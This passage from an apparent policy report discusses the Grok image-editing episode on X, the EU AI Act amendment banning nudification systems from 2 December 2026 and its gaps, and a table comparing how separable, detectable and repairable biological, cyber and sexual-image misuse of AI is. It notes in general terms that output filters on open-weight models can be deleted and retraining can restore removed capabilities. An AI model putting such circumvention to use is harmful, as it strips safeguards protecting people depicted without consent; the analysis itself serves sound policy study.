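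On 9 January the company limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Less than a week later, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A host can therefore tighten its safeguards quickly once it decides to, but it can't recall images that other people have seen and saved. Because Grok worked inside a social network, users could also publish a picture almost as soon as they made it, which left almost no time for anyone to intervene. The episode is better evidence that companies don't always use strong filters than that strong filters fail.

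### What the European ban forbids

Euronews (2026) reported that EU law had previously dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban undressing apps. The member states' governments and the European Parliament both added a ban during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the pressure for the ban to Grok.

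The final rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), apply from 2 December 2026. They cover realistic sexual material depicting an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. The rules differ for building, selling and using a system.

| Activity | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Building | Does not ban it. The prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images |
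| Selling or otherwise supplying a system meant for such material | Bans it |
| Supplying a general system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material | Bans it unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards |
| Using a system | Bans it only when a deployer's purpose is to make such material |

The Next Web describes the ban as covering tools whose "primary purpose" is undressing people. The legal text also covers general image models with poor safeguards. It requires providers to safeguard these models but lets them choose how. Suggested measures include cleaning the training data before the model is built, as well as refusal training, output filters and systems for detecting abuse.

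A developer that plans to publish its model's weights has fewer of these options, since anyone who downloads the model can remove an output filter. The legal test is whether the model can produce the banned material without "significant technical modification". If deleting a few lines of code doesn't count as significant, cleaning the training data may become the most practical way to comply. Regulators and courts will have to decide which modifications are significant.

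The ban also has gaps. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man at home who makes a fake nude of a colleague would therefore probably fall outside the ban on use, though he may be breaking criminal law. The rules on adults also exclude realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. The Grok pictures helped bring about the ban, but many of them put women in bikinis, and the ban would not have covered some of those.

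A ban on selling these systems can remove apps from app stores and advertisements, which will probably stop some people from acting on impulse. It won't remove open-weight image generators that people have already downloaded and modified. Police and platforms can delete copies of a picture, and its maker can be prosecuted, but the victim may never know whether every copy is gone.

### The answers side by side

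The answers differ within each kind of misuse as well as between them, so the table has two rows for each.

| Misuse | Separable from useful capabilities? | Harmful requests recognisable? | Harm stoppable or repairable later? | Unprotected substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: general assistants | Largely, for specialised knowledge | Often by subject, less often by intent | Partly, by screening DNA orders; very hard once an epidemic starts | Yes, open-weight models, though their help to novices is uncertain |
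| Biology and chemistry: design tools | Sometimes, but retraining can restore the capability | Rarely, because users often run the tools themselves | Partly, by controlling materials | Yes, most tools lack safeguards |
| Cyber: hacking | Mostly not | Sometimes from a pattern, rarely from one request | Often, but not for stolen secrets | Yes, typically within months |
| Cyber: phishing | No | Hardly ever | Often, by email providers and banks | Yes, including older models |
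| Sexual images: undressing applications | Yes, there is little useful to lose | Yes, but the developer wants them | Hardly | Yes, downloaded image generators |
| Sexual images: general image models | Partly, with some loss of quality | Usually, on a hosted service | Hardly | Yes, downloaded image generators |
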